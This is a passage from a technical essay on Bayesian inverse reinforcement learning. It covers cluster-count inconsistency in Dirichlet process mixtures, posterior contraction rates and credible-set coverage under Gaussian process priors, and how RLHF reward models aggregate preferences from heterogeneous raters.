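Suppose the town really has a fixed number of types, t. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, proved that for a wide range of models with α and d fixed, the posterior probability of exactly t clusters does not converge to 1 under either process as the number of people grows.

Miller and Harrison take their motivating example from genetics. Biologists had sampled 216 impalas from two subspecies, and other researchers used a Dirichlet process mixture to infer how many populations the animals came from. The model has infinitely many components, so the researchers counted clusters rather than components. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four components, the posterior often included a few tiny extra clusters, and it did not seem to settle on four as the sample grew.

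According to Miller and Harrison, the main cause is the cluster sizes the prior favours, not the growth of the expected number of clusters. For a given number of clusters, a Dirichlet process with α = 1 gives sizes a₁, …, aₜ a probability proportional to 1/(a₁ × … × aₜ). Among 1,000 people, a split into 999 and 1 is therefore about 250 times as likely as a split into 500 and 500.

The walkers example shows why the data don't remove these small clusters. Suppose everyone in town has the same reward, so one cluster is the right answer. Under the restaurant rule, an arrangement in which one particular person sits alone and the others share a cluster is α/(n − 1) times as probable as the single cluster. Any of the n people could be the one sitting alone, so these arrangements together have about α times the prior probability of the single cluster, however large the town is.

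Giving one person a separate reward multiplies the likelihood by about m(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of that person's record under the town's true reward. The ratio is below 1 for people who behave typically, but it can be well above 1 for the few whose mornings happened to be unusual. Its average over a large town is

Σ p(x) × m(x)/p(x) = Σ m(x) = 1.

The posterior odds of "one person apart" against "everyone together" therefore tend to α, the same as the prior odds. The same argument gives odds of α/2 for setting two people apart, α/3 for three, and so on. The sum α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) diverges, so the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero as the town grows. Miller and Harrison proved the equivalent result for normally distributed data from a single component in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* (2013).

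How much this matters in practice depends on α. If we count only groups of up to ten people, the probability of a single cluster in the limit is at most 25% when α = 1 and at most 97% when α = 0.01.

### Whether the theorem covers trajectories

Under ordinary conditions, Boltzmann-rational trajectories in a finite environment satisfy all five premises of the discrete-data case of Miller and Harrison's theorem.

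- The observations come from a discrete set. With finitely many states and actions and records of a fixed length, there are only finitely many trajectories. If episodes can last any number of steps, there are countably many, which the theorem also allows.
- At least one observation is possible under every parameter. The Boltzmann formula gives every action a positive probability as long as β and the rewards are finite, and the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward. Every trajectory the environment permits is therefore possible under every reward function. (With perfectly optimal experts, this premise can fail.)
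- The base measure is continuous. Normal and uniform distributions over reward weights qualify, but a finite list of candidate rewards does not.
- The parameters α and d are fixed in advance.
- The data are independent draws from a mixture of t components of the kind the model assumes. This holds if the observer samples people at random from t types and records each of them in the same environment, for the same number of steps and with the same rule for where they start.

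The last premise is stronger than necessary. When the set of possible trajectories is finite, the proof works for any sequence of them, so the result also holds for a design with a fixed number of trajectories per person. The proof requires the probability of a record under any single reward to be at most some constant times m(x). A finite set guarantees this, because probabilities never exceed 1 and m(x) has a minimum above zero.

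The theorem therefore applies to IRL with a fixed α, and the same condition also holds for mixtures fitted to pairwise choices when every answer is possible under every reward. *Posterior Distribution for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Yang, Ho and Jordan, 2019) states the discrete case with essentially the same premise, that at least one point has positive probability under every parameter.

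The theorem rules out certainty about the right number, but its explicit bound is weak. For a town with one type, ten mornings per walker, α = 1 and a standard normal G₀ for the gap, the bound in the proof guarantees only that the posterior probability of one cluster is eventually at most 98.9%. The direct calculation above shows that the limit is zero.

When only finitely many records are possible, the data can identify only a limited number of types. With ten mornings per walker, the limit is five. Miller and Harrison mention this kind of limit and note that the processes fail even when the number of types is within it.

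Although the extra clusters never disappear, they contain few people. For data that consist of a component's location plus smooth noise, such as normal noise, Ascolani proved that if α is above some threshold, the posterior number of clusters grows in proportion to α log n, much as it does under the prior. Ascolani also proved that the share of observations assigned outside the K true components shrinks to zero almost as fast as 1/√n. Ascolani argues that the inconsistency comes largely from using the number of groups to summarise a clustering, and conjectures that under a Pitman–Yor process the number would grow like n^d. Tiny clusters hardly affect a prediction about the next person, but they would matter a great deal to a system that gave every cluster equal weight.

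### Learning α from the data

The theorem doesn't cover the common practice of putting a prior on α. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that such a prior can make the posterior settle on the true number of clusters. When the data fit a small number of clusters, the posterior for α moves towards zero at a rate of about 1/log n, which makes extra clusters increasingly unlikely. Under the same conditions, the posterior doesn't settle on the true number for any fixed α.

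Those conditions are demanding. Each observation must equal its component's location plus bounded noise. The components must be "completely separated", with locations so far apart that no observation could have come from two of them. The prior on α must behave like a power of α near zero and have a light enough tail. In one example, with a single component and uniform noise, the proof covers gamma priors with a rate of at least 38. An exponential prior with a rate of 38 has a mean of 0.026, so it favours very few clusters before any data are seen.

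Two types of Boltzmann-rational walker never meet the separation condition, however different their values are, because either type can produce any record. A town with only one type meets the condition trivially, but the theorem still doesn't cover it, because a record of walks is not a location plus bounded noise.

This may be more than a technicality, because the proof requires the combined odds of all the unnecessary splits, leaving out the factor α, to stay bounded as the sample grows. For the one-type town, those odds include 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit and could cancel the effect of the shrinking α. It seems to be an open question whether a prior on α gives the right number of types from trajectories. However, *CliPS* (2026), a paper on identifying clusters in mixture models, reports in general terms that with such a prior, Dirichlet process mixtures can consistently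 estimate the number of clusters.

Simulations in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) suggest that the problem is modest in practice when the model is otherwise right. They generated 50 data sets from four overlapping normal components, the smallest with 1% of the data, and gave α an exponential prior with mean 1. With 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process mixture still tended to produce too many clusters. But researchers usually report one representative clustering rather than the whole posterior. When Chaumeny and colleagues chose that clustering using variation of information, they got exactly four clusters in all 50 data sets.

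### A prior on the number of components

A more direct approach is to treat the number of types as unknown and give it a prior. A mixture of finite mixtures generates data in four steps:

- draw the number of components K from a distribution on 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- draw the K population shares from a Dirichlet distribution whose K parameters all equal some number, often 1;
- draw each component's reward function from G₀;
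- assign each person to a component according to the shares, and generate their behaviour from its reward.

If K has a geometric distribution with mean 10, the expected number of clusters never exceeds 10, however many people the observer adds. With Dirichlet parameters of 1, every list of cluster shares is equally likely, so the prior gives no extra weight to one dominant group and several tiny ones.

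Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior for K converges to the truth when the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind and the mixtures are identifiable, meaning that different mixtures give different distributions of data. Miller and Harrison report that a well-built sampler for this model is nearly identical to one for a Dirichlet process mixture, so computation is not a good reason to avoid the model. With ten mornings of data per walker, however, identifiability fails above five types, so evidence for a sixth would have to come from longer records or from the prior.

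A finite model does not automatically solve the problem. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends Miller and Harrison's theorem to several finite mixtures in which the researcher sets K to a generous upper limit. It also extends an existing repair to Pitman–Yor mixtures. The repair merges small extra components in each posterior sample, and the resulting count converges to the true number. Using it requires knowing how fast the model's estimate of G converges. For Pitman–Yor mixtures the known rate is only logarithmic, so with realistic sample sizes the repair could merge away a small group that really exists.

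Whether a mixture is finite or infinite may matter less than the priors chosen within it. *From here to infinity* (2017) compared the two types with matched priors and found that those priors influenced the number of clusters more than the type of mixture did.

Both kinds of mixture also find too many clusters when the model of each component is wrong. Chaumeny and colleagues repeated their simulation with a model that required the two measurements to be uncorrelated within each component, although they were correlated in one of the four true components. With either mixture, the representative clustering usually had seven clusters, and in one example four of the fitted components covered the single correlated one.

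IRL is especially prone to inferring the wrong number of kinds of people, because nobody has an exact model of how people choose. If the model omits a relevant feature, such as the weather, a mixture of finite mixtures can split one kind of person into several, just as a Dirichlet process can. More data would then concentrate the posterior on the wrong number.

### Twenty trajectories and two types

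In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Sai Anirudh Katupilla and Shreeya Dasa Lakshminath recently tested these priors on a 10 × 10 objectworld with 16 yes-or-no features, which record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. One of the two simulated experts liked being near red objects and disliked being near blue ones, and the other had the opposite tastes. Each supplied 10 trajectories of 20 steps. The model used α = 5 and β = 5, with a standard normal G₀ for the weights.

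With α = 5, a Dirichlet process gives an expected 8.5 clusters among 20 trajectories and only a 0.04% probability of exactly two. The sampler nevertheless reached two clusters after about 250 sweeps through the data, and by the end of 500 it had sorted every trajectory correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1 (a perfect match with the true clustering, where chance gives about 0). A few hundred recorded steps were therefore enough data to outweigh a prior that strongly favored many more types.

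The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the clusters. After scaling all weight vectors to length 1, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.355 between each true vector and the nearest inferred one. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights were almost unrelated to the true ones. A single reward fitted to all the data by maximum-entropy IRL was closer, at 1.194, although they caution that the two figures measure different things. They also write that the method recovered the relevant weights accurately, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 1.355. One possible reason for the error is that their default grid contained no blue objects, so behaviour there could not reveal anyone's preferences about blue.

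They also varied α, using one random seed and 300 sweeps. The second column below gives the expected number of clusters under each prior.

| α | Expected before data | Clusters found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.547 |

The tests used a single seed, so they can't separate the effect of α from chance. The number of clusters varied little with α, but the first three runs agree to three decimal places on both the index and the weight error, which suggests that the sampler made the same moves each time and got stuck in the same place. The run with α = 5 still had three clusters after 300 sweeps, whereas the main run, with the same α, had settled on two by about sweep 250. Katupilla and Lakshminath say that the sampler needs more than 300 sweeps to leave an intermediate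 state. They nevertheless conclude that these tests show α = 5 "robustly recovers" the two true types, although every run in the tests found three or four.

For the three-type test, they added an expert who liked black objects and disliked green ones, making 30 trajectories in all. The abstract says that the sampler found the correct number of clusters in all runs, and the discussion also says that it found the correct number. On the default grid, the sampler's clustering had an index of 0.58, and values of α from 5 to 15 did no better. Only one of the 20 other random grids they checked contained red, blue and black objects. On that grid the index was 0.48, and they report that the sampler found three clusters only briefly, between sweeps 150 and 250, and "cannot sustain the partition" because it kept merging the experts who liked blue with those who liked black. This contradicts the abstract's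 claim about all runs.

Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the failure to the environment, where the two experts' paths overlapped too much, and not to the prior or the sampler. The paths did overlap, but their tests don't rule out the other two causes. The expected number of clusters among 30 trajectories is 10.2 when α = 5, so α did not push the sampler towards fewer than three. They never varied the base measure, G₀, so it remains a possible cause. Their sampler also evaluates a new cluster by drawing one reward at random from G₀ and checking how well it explains the trajectory. A single draw of 16 weights rarely fits well, so new clusters seldom open even when the data support them.

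The software also affected the count. To save time, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several processors and matched up the clusters after each sweep, treating two clusters as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth. Eight processors made the program 4.79 times as fast, but the index on the two-type problem fell to 0.14. With 16 processors, the index fell to 0.035 and the program reported 16 to 18 clusters, because small random differences between processors made it count one cluster as many.

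## How fast belief narrows, and on what

A posterior can converge on one quantity and stay uncertain about another, however much data there is. Under a Dirichlet process mixture, for example, predictions about the next person can keep improving even though the inferred number of clusters never settles. With a Gaussian process prior over one person's reward function, how fast the posterior narrows depends on how well the kernel matches the true reward. In IRL, belief about some parts of the reward does not narrow at all.

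### Contraction and its rate

Let R₀ be the true reward function and n the number of observations. The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if, for some large constant M,

P(‖R − R₀‖ > Mεₙ | n observations) → 0.

Nearly all the posterior probability then lies within Mεₙ of the truth. When the unknown is a short list of numbers, the usual rate is n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves the error. The rate is slower when the unknown is a whole function.

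The theory is easiest to follow if the observer can read the rewards at n places directly, with some normal noise. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, showed that the rate then follows from the concentration function:

C(ε) = min ‖h‖² − log P(‖W‖ < ε).

The minimum is over functions h that stay within ε of R₀ and belong to the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and ‖h‖² is the squared norm in that space. W is a draw from the prior, and ‖W‖ is its largest absolute value. The posterior contracts at any rate εₙ for which

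C(εₙ) ≤ nεₙ².

The first term of C is the cost of approximating the truth with functions that suit the kernel. The second term depends only on the prior. It is large when draws rarely stay close to zero everywhere, as happens when they are jagged. Up to constants, the two terms add up to minus the logarithm of the prior probability of landing within ε of R₀. The data favour the truth over a function at distance ε by a factor of roughly exp(nε²), so the inequality holds once n observations can make up for how little probability the prior put near the truth. (For most priors, a theorem like this also needs a limit on how complicated the draws are. For Gaussian processes, the same inequality supplies it.)

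When the prior is Brownian motion, a very jagged random curve, the second term is about 1/ε². Since 1/ε² ≤ nε² requires ε to be at least n^(−1/4), this term alone keeps the rate from being better than n^(−1/4), however smooth the true reward is.

### Too rough and too smooth

The Matérn kernels are a family whose draws have an adjustable smoothness a, which is roughly the number of times a draw can be differentiated. Let the true reward have smoothness b and depend on J features. In their 2011 paper, van der Vaart and van Zanten derive the rate

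n^(−min(a, b)/(2a + J)).

The best rate that any method can guarantee for such rewards is n^(−b/(2b + J)), and the formula reaches it only when a = b. The second term of C slows the posterior when the prior is too rough, and the first term slows it when the prior is too smooth. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, but Castillo showed in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (2008) that such bounds are typically tight.

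The squared-exponential kernel is an extreme case of a smooth prior. Its second term is tiny, growing only like a power of log(1/ε), so the posterior contracts at nearly n^(−1/2) if the true reward is analytic. If the true reward has limited smoothness b, the first term can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. With a fixed length scale, the rate is then only

(log n)^(−(b/2 − J/4)), for b above J/2.

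Van der Vaart and van Zanten also proved that the posterior really does narrow this slowly for a class of such rewards. The posterior probability of a ball around the truth tends to zero even when the ball's radius shrinks only like a power of 1/log n.

The comparison uses a reward that depends only on how noisy a place is and has smoothness 1. It has no jumps, but its slope can change abruptly at many noise levels. The last column shows how much more data an observer with 1,000 observations needs to halve the error bound.

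| Prior | Rate | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, a = ½ | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Matérn, a = 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Matérn, a = 3 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Squared-exponential, fixed length scale | (log n)^(−1/4) | 10⁴⁵ times |
| Squared-exponential, prior on length scale | n^(−1/3)(log n)^(5/6) | about 20 times |

The last row gives the fix from *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2009), which puts a prior on the length scale ℓ by giving 1/ℓ^J a gamma distribution. The posterior then contracts at the best possible rate, apart from a power of log n, for every smoothness b, so the researcher doesn't need to know b. This works because shorter length scales make draws rougher. With one feature and b = 1, a suitable length scale is about n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand observations and 0.01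 for a million.

The theorem covers only a bounded region of feature space, and van der Vaart and van Zanten knew of no rate for functions on the whole space. It also uses one length scale for all the features, so J is the number of features on the researcher's list, including irrelevant ones. With 16 features and b = 1, the rate is n^(−1/18) before the logarithmic factor, and halving the error takes about 262,000 times as much data. GPIRL's separate weight for each feature might reduce the amount of data needed, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

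### When credible intervals are too narrow

A fast rate doesn't guarantee that the posterior's spread reflects its actual error. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability, but its coverage, which is how often such a set would contain the truth over many repetitions of the data collection, can be far below 95%.

A reward function is a sum of components, from broad trends to fine detail. Suppose one fine component has a true size of 1, and the prior gives it mean zero and variance 0.01. The observer measures it with noise of variance 1/n. At n = 100, the posterior mean is 0.5 on average and the 95% interval extends only 0.14 either side of the posterior mean, so it almost never contains the true size. At n = 10,000, the interval contains the true size 83% of the time.

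A model with finitely many unknowns eventually recovers in this way, but a function has infinitely many components. A prior that is too smooth gives the finer components far too little variance, so at every sample size some of them have not yet recovered, just as this one had not at n = 100.

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, report that credible sets typically have good coverage when the prior is rougher than the truth, but can have zero coverage when it is smoother. A deliberately rough prior makes the estimate less accurate, and nobody knows how smooth the truth is. Researchers therefore often estimate the smoothness from the data, by choosing the value that maximises the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

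Szabó and colleagues proved that this fails for some truths, which they call "inconvenient". In their example, long gaps of zero components are followed by finer, nonzero ones. If the data reveal components only up to the end of a gap, the function looks smoother than it is, and the credible set is too narrow. A person with broad tastes and some very particular ones, but little in between, could have a reward like this. No statistical method can avoid the problem completely, because no confidence set can be as small as possible at every level of smoothness and still cover every truth.

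The good news is a condition that rules out such gaps. A function has a "polished tail" if, for constants L₀ and ρ and all N beyond some point,

Σ θᵢ² over i ≥ N is at most L₀ × Σ θᵢ² over N ≤ i ≤ ρN,

where θᵢ is the size of the i-th component. For these functions, the credible sets cover the truth with probability tending to 1 once the researcher widens them by a large enough constant factor. Szabó and colleagues argue that few functions fail the condition, partly because a draw from any of their priors satisfies it with probability one. That should reassure someone who believes the prior, but it provides no evidence about how people's rewards are distributed.

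The squared-exponential kernel gives worse coverage. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) studied a close approximation to it and chose the length scale by the same maximisation. They proved that coverage tends to zero for every "self-similar" truth, one whose components shrink at a steady polynomial rate. Widening the sets by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) does not prevent this. Self-similar functions have polished tails, so they are among the truths that the priors of Szabó and colleagues handle well, and failures with this kernel are therefore typical.

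The cause is a fitted length scale that is slightly too long, which hardly harms the estimate but makes the credible set narrower than the error. Hadji and Szabó show that widening the sets by a multiple of log n restores coverage for functions with polished tails, and that adding a logarithmic correction to the choice of length scale restores it for self-similar functions. Widening by a constant also gives good coverage when the true function is analytic and sufficiently smooth. Their proofs concern an idealised form of regression, but simulations of ordinary regression and yes-or-no data showed the same problem in small samples. A planner that uses such a posterior to decide when to avoid unfamiliar places would be less cautious than its designer intended.

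### What carries over to IRL

The 2008 and 2009 theorems also cover yes-or-no answers whose probability is a logistic function of the unknown function's value, which is how a Boltzmann-rational walker chooses between two routes. But they measure the error in the predicted probabilities, averaged over the situations that produce the data. The prediction for a walker depends only on the difference in reward between the two routes, so it can be accurate even when the estimated rewards are far off.

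How belief narrows also depends on which situations are observed. For observations at random places, van der Vaart and van Zanten's 2011 theorem requires every part of the region to have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data, and this condition fails when people avoid what they dislike.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid any such requirement by changing how they measure the error. They study a standard non-Bayesian estimator for rewards that are linear in known features, with true weights θ and estimated weights θ̂. They prove that

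(θ̂ − θ)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ)

falls like 1/n with the number of trajectories, where A is the curvature of the loss at θ. If changing the weights in some direction leaves behaviour the same, the curvature in that direction is zero, and an error of any size there counts as nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees fast learning of whatever the behaviour reveals and gives no guarantee about the rest.

In this example, the rewards of the park and the street again have independent standard normal priors, so their gap and their sum are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the true gap is 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, each morning gives about as much information about the gap as one measurement of it with noise of variance 6. The table gives the posterior standard deviations under this approximation.

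| Mornings | Gap | Sum | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The park's reward is half the gap plus half the sum, so our uncertainty about it falls a little and then stops falling. If a canal path has a known reward of 0.5, the probability that the walker prefers the park to the canal rises from 31% to 50% and stays there. The posterior for the sum keeps its exact shape, because rewards with the same gap keep their prior odds. If the prior for the sum had two peaks, the posterior would still have both, however many mornings we observed.

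Belief about the sum can narrow only if the prior makes the sum and the gap dependent. Suppose the observer starts out more certain about the street's reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Learning that the gap is exactly 1 then lowers the standard deviation of the sum from 1.12 to 0.89. The expected rewards become 0.8 for the park and −0.2 for the street, whereas the original prior gives 0.5 and −0.5 from the same walks.

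### Choosing where to watch

Opening the canal path would narrow belief about the sum too. If the park is really worth 1 and the observer is already certain that the gap is 1, watching the walker choose between the canal and the park for 100 mornings reduces the standard deviation of the park's reward from 0.71 to about 0.22.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The environments share one reward function but differ in where the person starts and where actions lead. The method uses the same kind of curvature as before to measure how strongly behaviour in each environment depends on each direction of the reward. It first tries every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment that would give the largest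 ratio of new information to existing information in any single direction.

If the first phase takes at most half the budget and each round has a moderate number of trajectories, the value lost in the worst of the available environments is roughly inversely proportional to the total number of trajectories. That rate depends on how many directions of the reward the environments jointly reveal, rather than on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound on lost value has a second term for directions that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations from the same set can't reduce that term.

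Villin and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in known features, that its weight vector is shorter than a known limit B, and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. If the expert departs from this model, this adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The method has no prior, but B partly acts like one because the second term grows with B². In the directions that no environment reveals, the guarantee depends on how well the researcher chose B, which limits how strongly the expert can care about anything.

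The first experiment gave the learner 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments, then tested the learned reward in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the first kind of set, all the environments differ from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some are near-duplicates and others are very unusual.

| Choice of environment | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
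|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly diverse set, nearly all the benefit came from using several environments, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. Active choice made a clear difference in the unevenly diverse set. The version without a first phase did best, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

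In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, that version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the simulated expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. In both experiments, the simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real people.

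### Guarantees for learning from comparisons

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study a learner that sees only comparisons. In each episode, it runs two policies from the same starting state, and a person says which trajectory they prefer. The probability of each answer is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. The learner must infer which steps were good from this one bit of feedback per episode.

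For every Matérn kernel, the learner's average loss per episode relative to the best policy provably tends to zero. This is the first such guarantee for a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. The speed depends heavily on the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action together. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 33 times as many episodes in two dimensions and about a billion times as many in ten. Long episodes also make learning harder, because their total rewards can differ so much that the person's answer is almost certain in advance and carries little information.

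The guarantee concerns how well the learner acts in the environment where it trains, not whether it finds the true reward.

The theorem also makes a strong assumption about the true reward, which must have norm at most 1 in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a kernel the researcher already knows. The transition probabilities must meet a similar condition. The algorithm's exploration noise is drawn from a Gaussian process, and such draws almost surely fall outside that space. Pavlovic and colleagues handle this by showing that a draw is very likely to lie close to some function in a larger ball of the space, but they make no such allowance for the true reward. A Bayesian whose prior was a Gaussian process with the same kernel would therefore assign probability zero to the theorem's assumption about the reward.

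Van der Vaart and van Zanten criticised the same assumption in earlier work on regression. Functions in the kernel's space are smoother than the prior's own draws, so they are the easiest for the prior to learn, and results about them overstate how fast it learns. The driver's reward, which jumps near police cars, is outside the space of every Matérn kernel, because those spaces contain only continuous functions.

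## Preferences pooled from many people

The reward function for a language model usually comes from many people, each of whom answers only a few questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit one reward function r to all the raters' choices between pairs of answers. The standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. The formula allows for careless raters. It doesn't allow for raters who want different things, because they all share r.

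### One reward as a voting rule

Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the rest prefer B by 5. A then wins 0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.007, or 55%, of the comparisons. The best-fitting single reward puts A ahead by 0.20, although the average reward across raters puts B ahead by 0.5. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the fitted reward, because someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it 99% of the time.

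*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. It also shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, instead favours answers with a high Borda count. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, how often it beats the alternatives.

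For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B gets the highest Borda count and the highest Bradley–Terry reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. Developers who fit a single reward to a mixed population are therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without having chosen to, and its winner depends on which other answers they included.

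*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups have different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry reward has a prediction error that no amount of data removes. Its lower bound on this error rises as the groups' preferences move further apart. In simulated tasks, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that a single reward averaged the goals of different groups. When one group was in the majority, the reward matched that group and ignored the others.

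### Two towns with the same answers

The obvious remedy is a mixture model with a separate reward for each group, but the data may not determine the groups. For example, two towns might each have a park, a canal path, a busy street and two equally large groups of walkers.

- In the first town, half the people rank the routes park, canal, street, and the other half rank them street, canal, park.
- In the second town, half rank them canal, park, street, and the other half rank them street, park, canal.

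| Answer | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers park to street | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers park to canal | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers canal to street | 50% | 50% |
| Same person prefers park to canal and canal to street | 50% | 0% |

If the observer records only anonymous comparisons, the two towns produce identical data, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however much data is collected. The difference matters to anyone looking for a compromise, because everybody's second choice is the canal in the first town and the park in the second.

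A base measure G₀ can settle the question without anyone noticing. Suppose G₀ only allows rewards that are multiples of a route's greenery, and the canal is greener than the street but less green than the park. The canal then comes second in every possible ranking, so the second town has prior probability zero.

One solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to ask the same person two questions and keep the answers linked. Mao and Wu (2020) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* that when each of k groups has one fixed ranking, a learner needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 linked comparisons. Two are enough for two or three groups, and four are enough for eight. When noise has made the rankings nearly random, halving the remaining signal multiplies the number of rankings needed by 4 for one group, 16 for two equal groups and 256 for eight.

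Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split on one question could come from people who answer at random, from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference but have to pick something. Repeating the question separates firm views from the other two cases, because people with firm views don't contradict their own earlier answers, even though two different people disagree half the time. Letting people abstain then separates those with no preference from those who answer at random.

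Repeating a question helps distinguish noise from firm views only if a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their views. If a rater remembers a noisy first answer and repeats it, it would look like a firm view. Repeats and abstentions also can't distinguish between the two towns above, where every disagreement is firm, because that requires asking the same person different questions.

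Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable, meaning that the data determine the mixture except for a set of parameter values with zero volume (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). There must also be enough options. Three routes give only three pairwise frequencies, but two groups have five unknowns (two reward gaps in each group, and the share of people in the first). Five routes give ten frequencies for nine unknowns.

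The exceptions include two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards, which make every frequency 50%. Real groups are never exactly opposite, but near this case every frequency is close to 50%, and telling one mixture from another takes a lot of data. Generic identifiability therefore helps least with a polarised population, where a mixture model matters most. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a related result by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that unobserved groups are a reason to collect richer feedback than choices between two answers.

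### Longer rankings

Ranking several answers at once gives more information than comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, the rater picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, then picks from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures of k such models and gives an example with four answers. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in which order of A and B goes with which order of C and D. No set of three answers contains both pairs, so rankings of three answers can't distinguish the populations, but rankings of all four can.

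They also adapt a 2016 theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia to prove that rankings of m answers cannot identify some mixtures of k groups when m is at most 2k − 1. With three groups, for example, rankings must include at least six answers to avoid this problem. The proof uses an artificial case in which every group gives the same reward to all the answers but one, so only that answer's position in the ranking is informative. Typical mixtures may be easier to identify.

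Li and colleagues tested this with a small language model and artificial rankings. When there were three or four groups and each ranking covered only two answers, the model assigned rankings to groups barely more accurately than guessing, even with 100,000 rankings. Accuracy improved when each ranking covered more answers.

Long human rankings are expensive to collect, so MoPLEx extends short ones by generating extra answers with the base language model and placing them all, unranked, below the answers that people ranked. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture is identifiable if there are at least k extra answers and each group gives them distinct rewards. To support placing the extra answers last, they report a check in which over 81% of them scored below the existing answers.

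However, the proof relies on how often each group ranks a generated answer first. MoPLEx doesn't collect that information and instead assumes that everyone in every group ranks the generated answers last. The extra answers can therefore help the algorithm find a solution, but they add only an assumption about people's rewards to the likelihood, much as a prior would.

The experiments used two data sets. UltraFeedback ranks four answers by each of four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the experiments treated each criterion as a group. Persona has pairwise comparisons of answers, made by 12 profiles that differ in age, sex and race. The table gives the best competitor of each kind in each column.

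| Method | UltraFeedback, correct group | UltraFeedback, correct order | Persona, correct group | Persona, correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | none | 63.3% | none | 57.7% |
| Mixture of Bradley–Terry models | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

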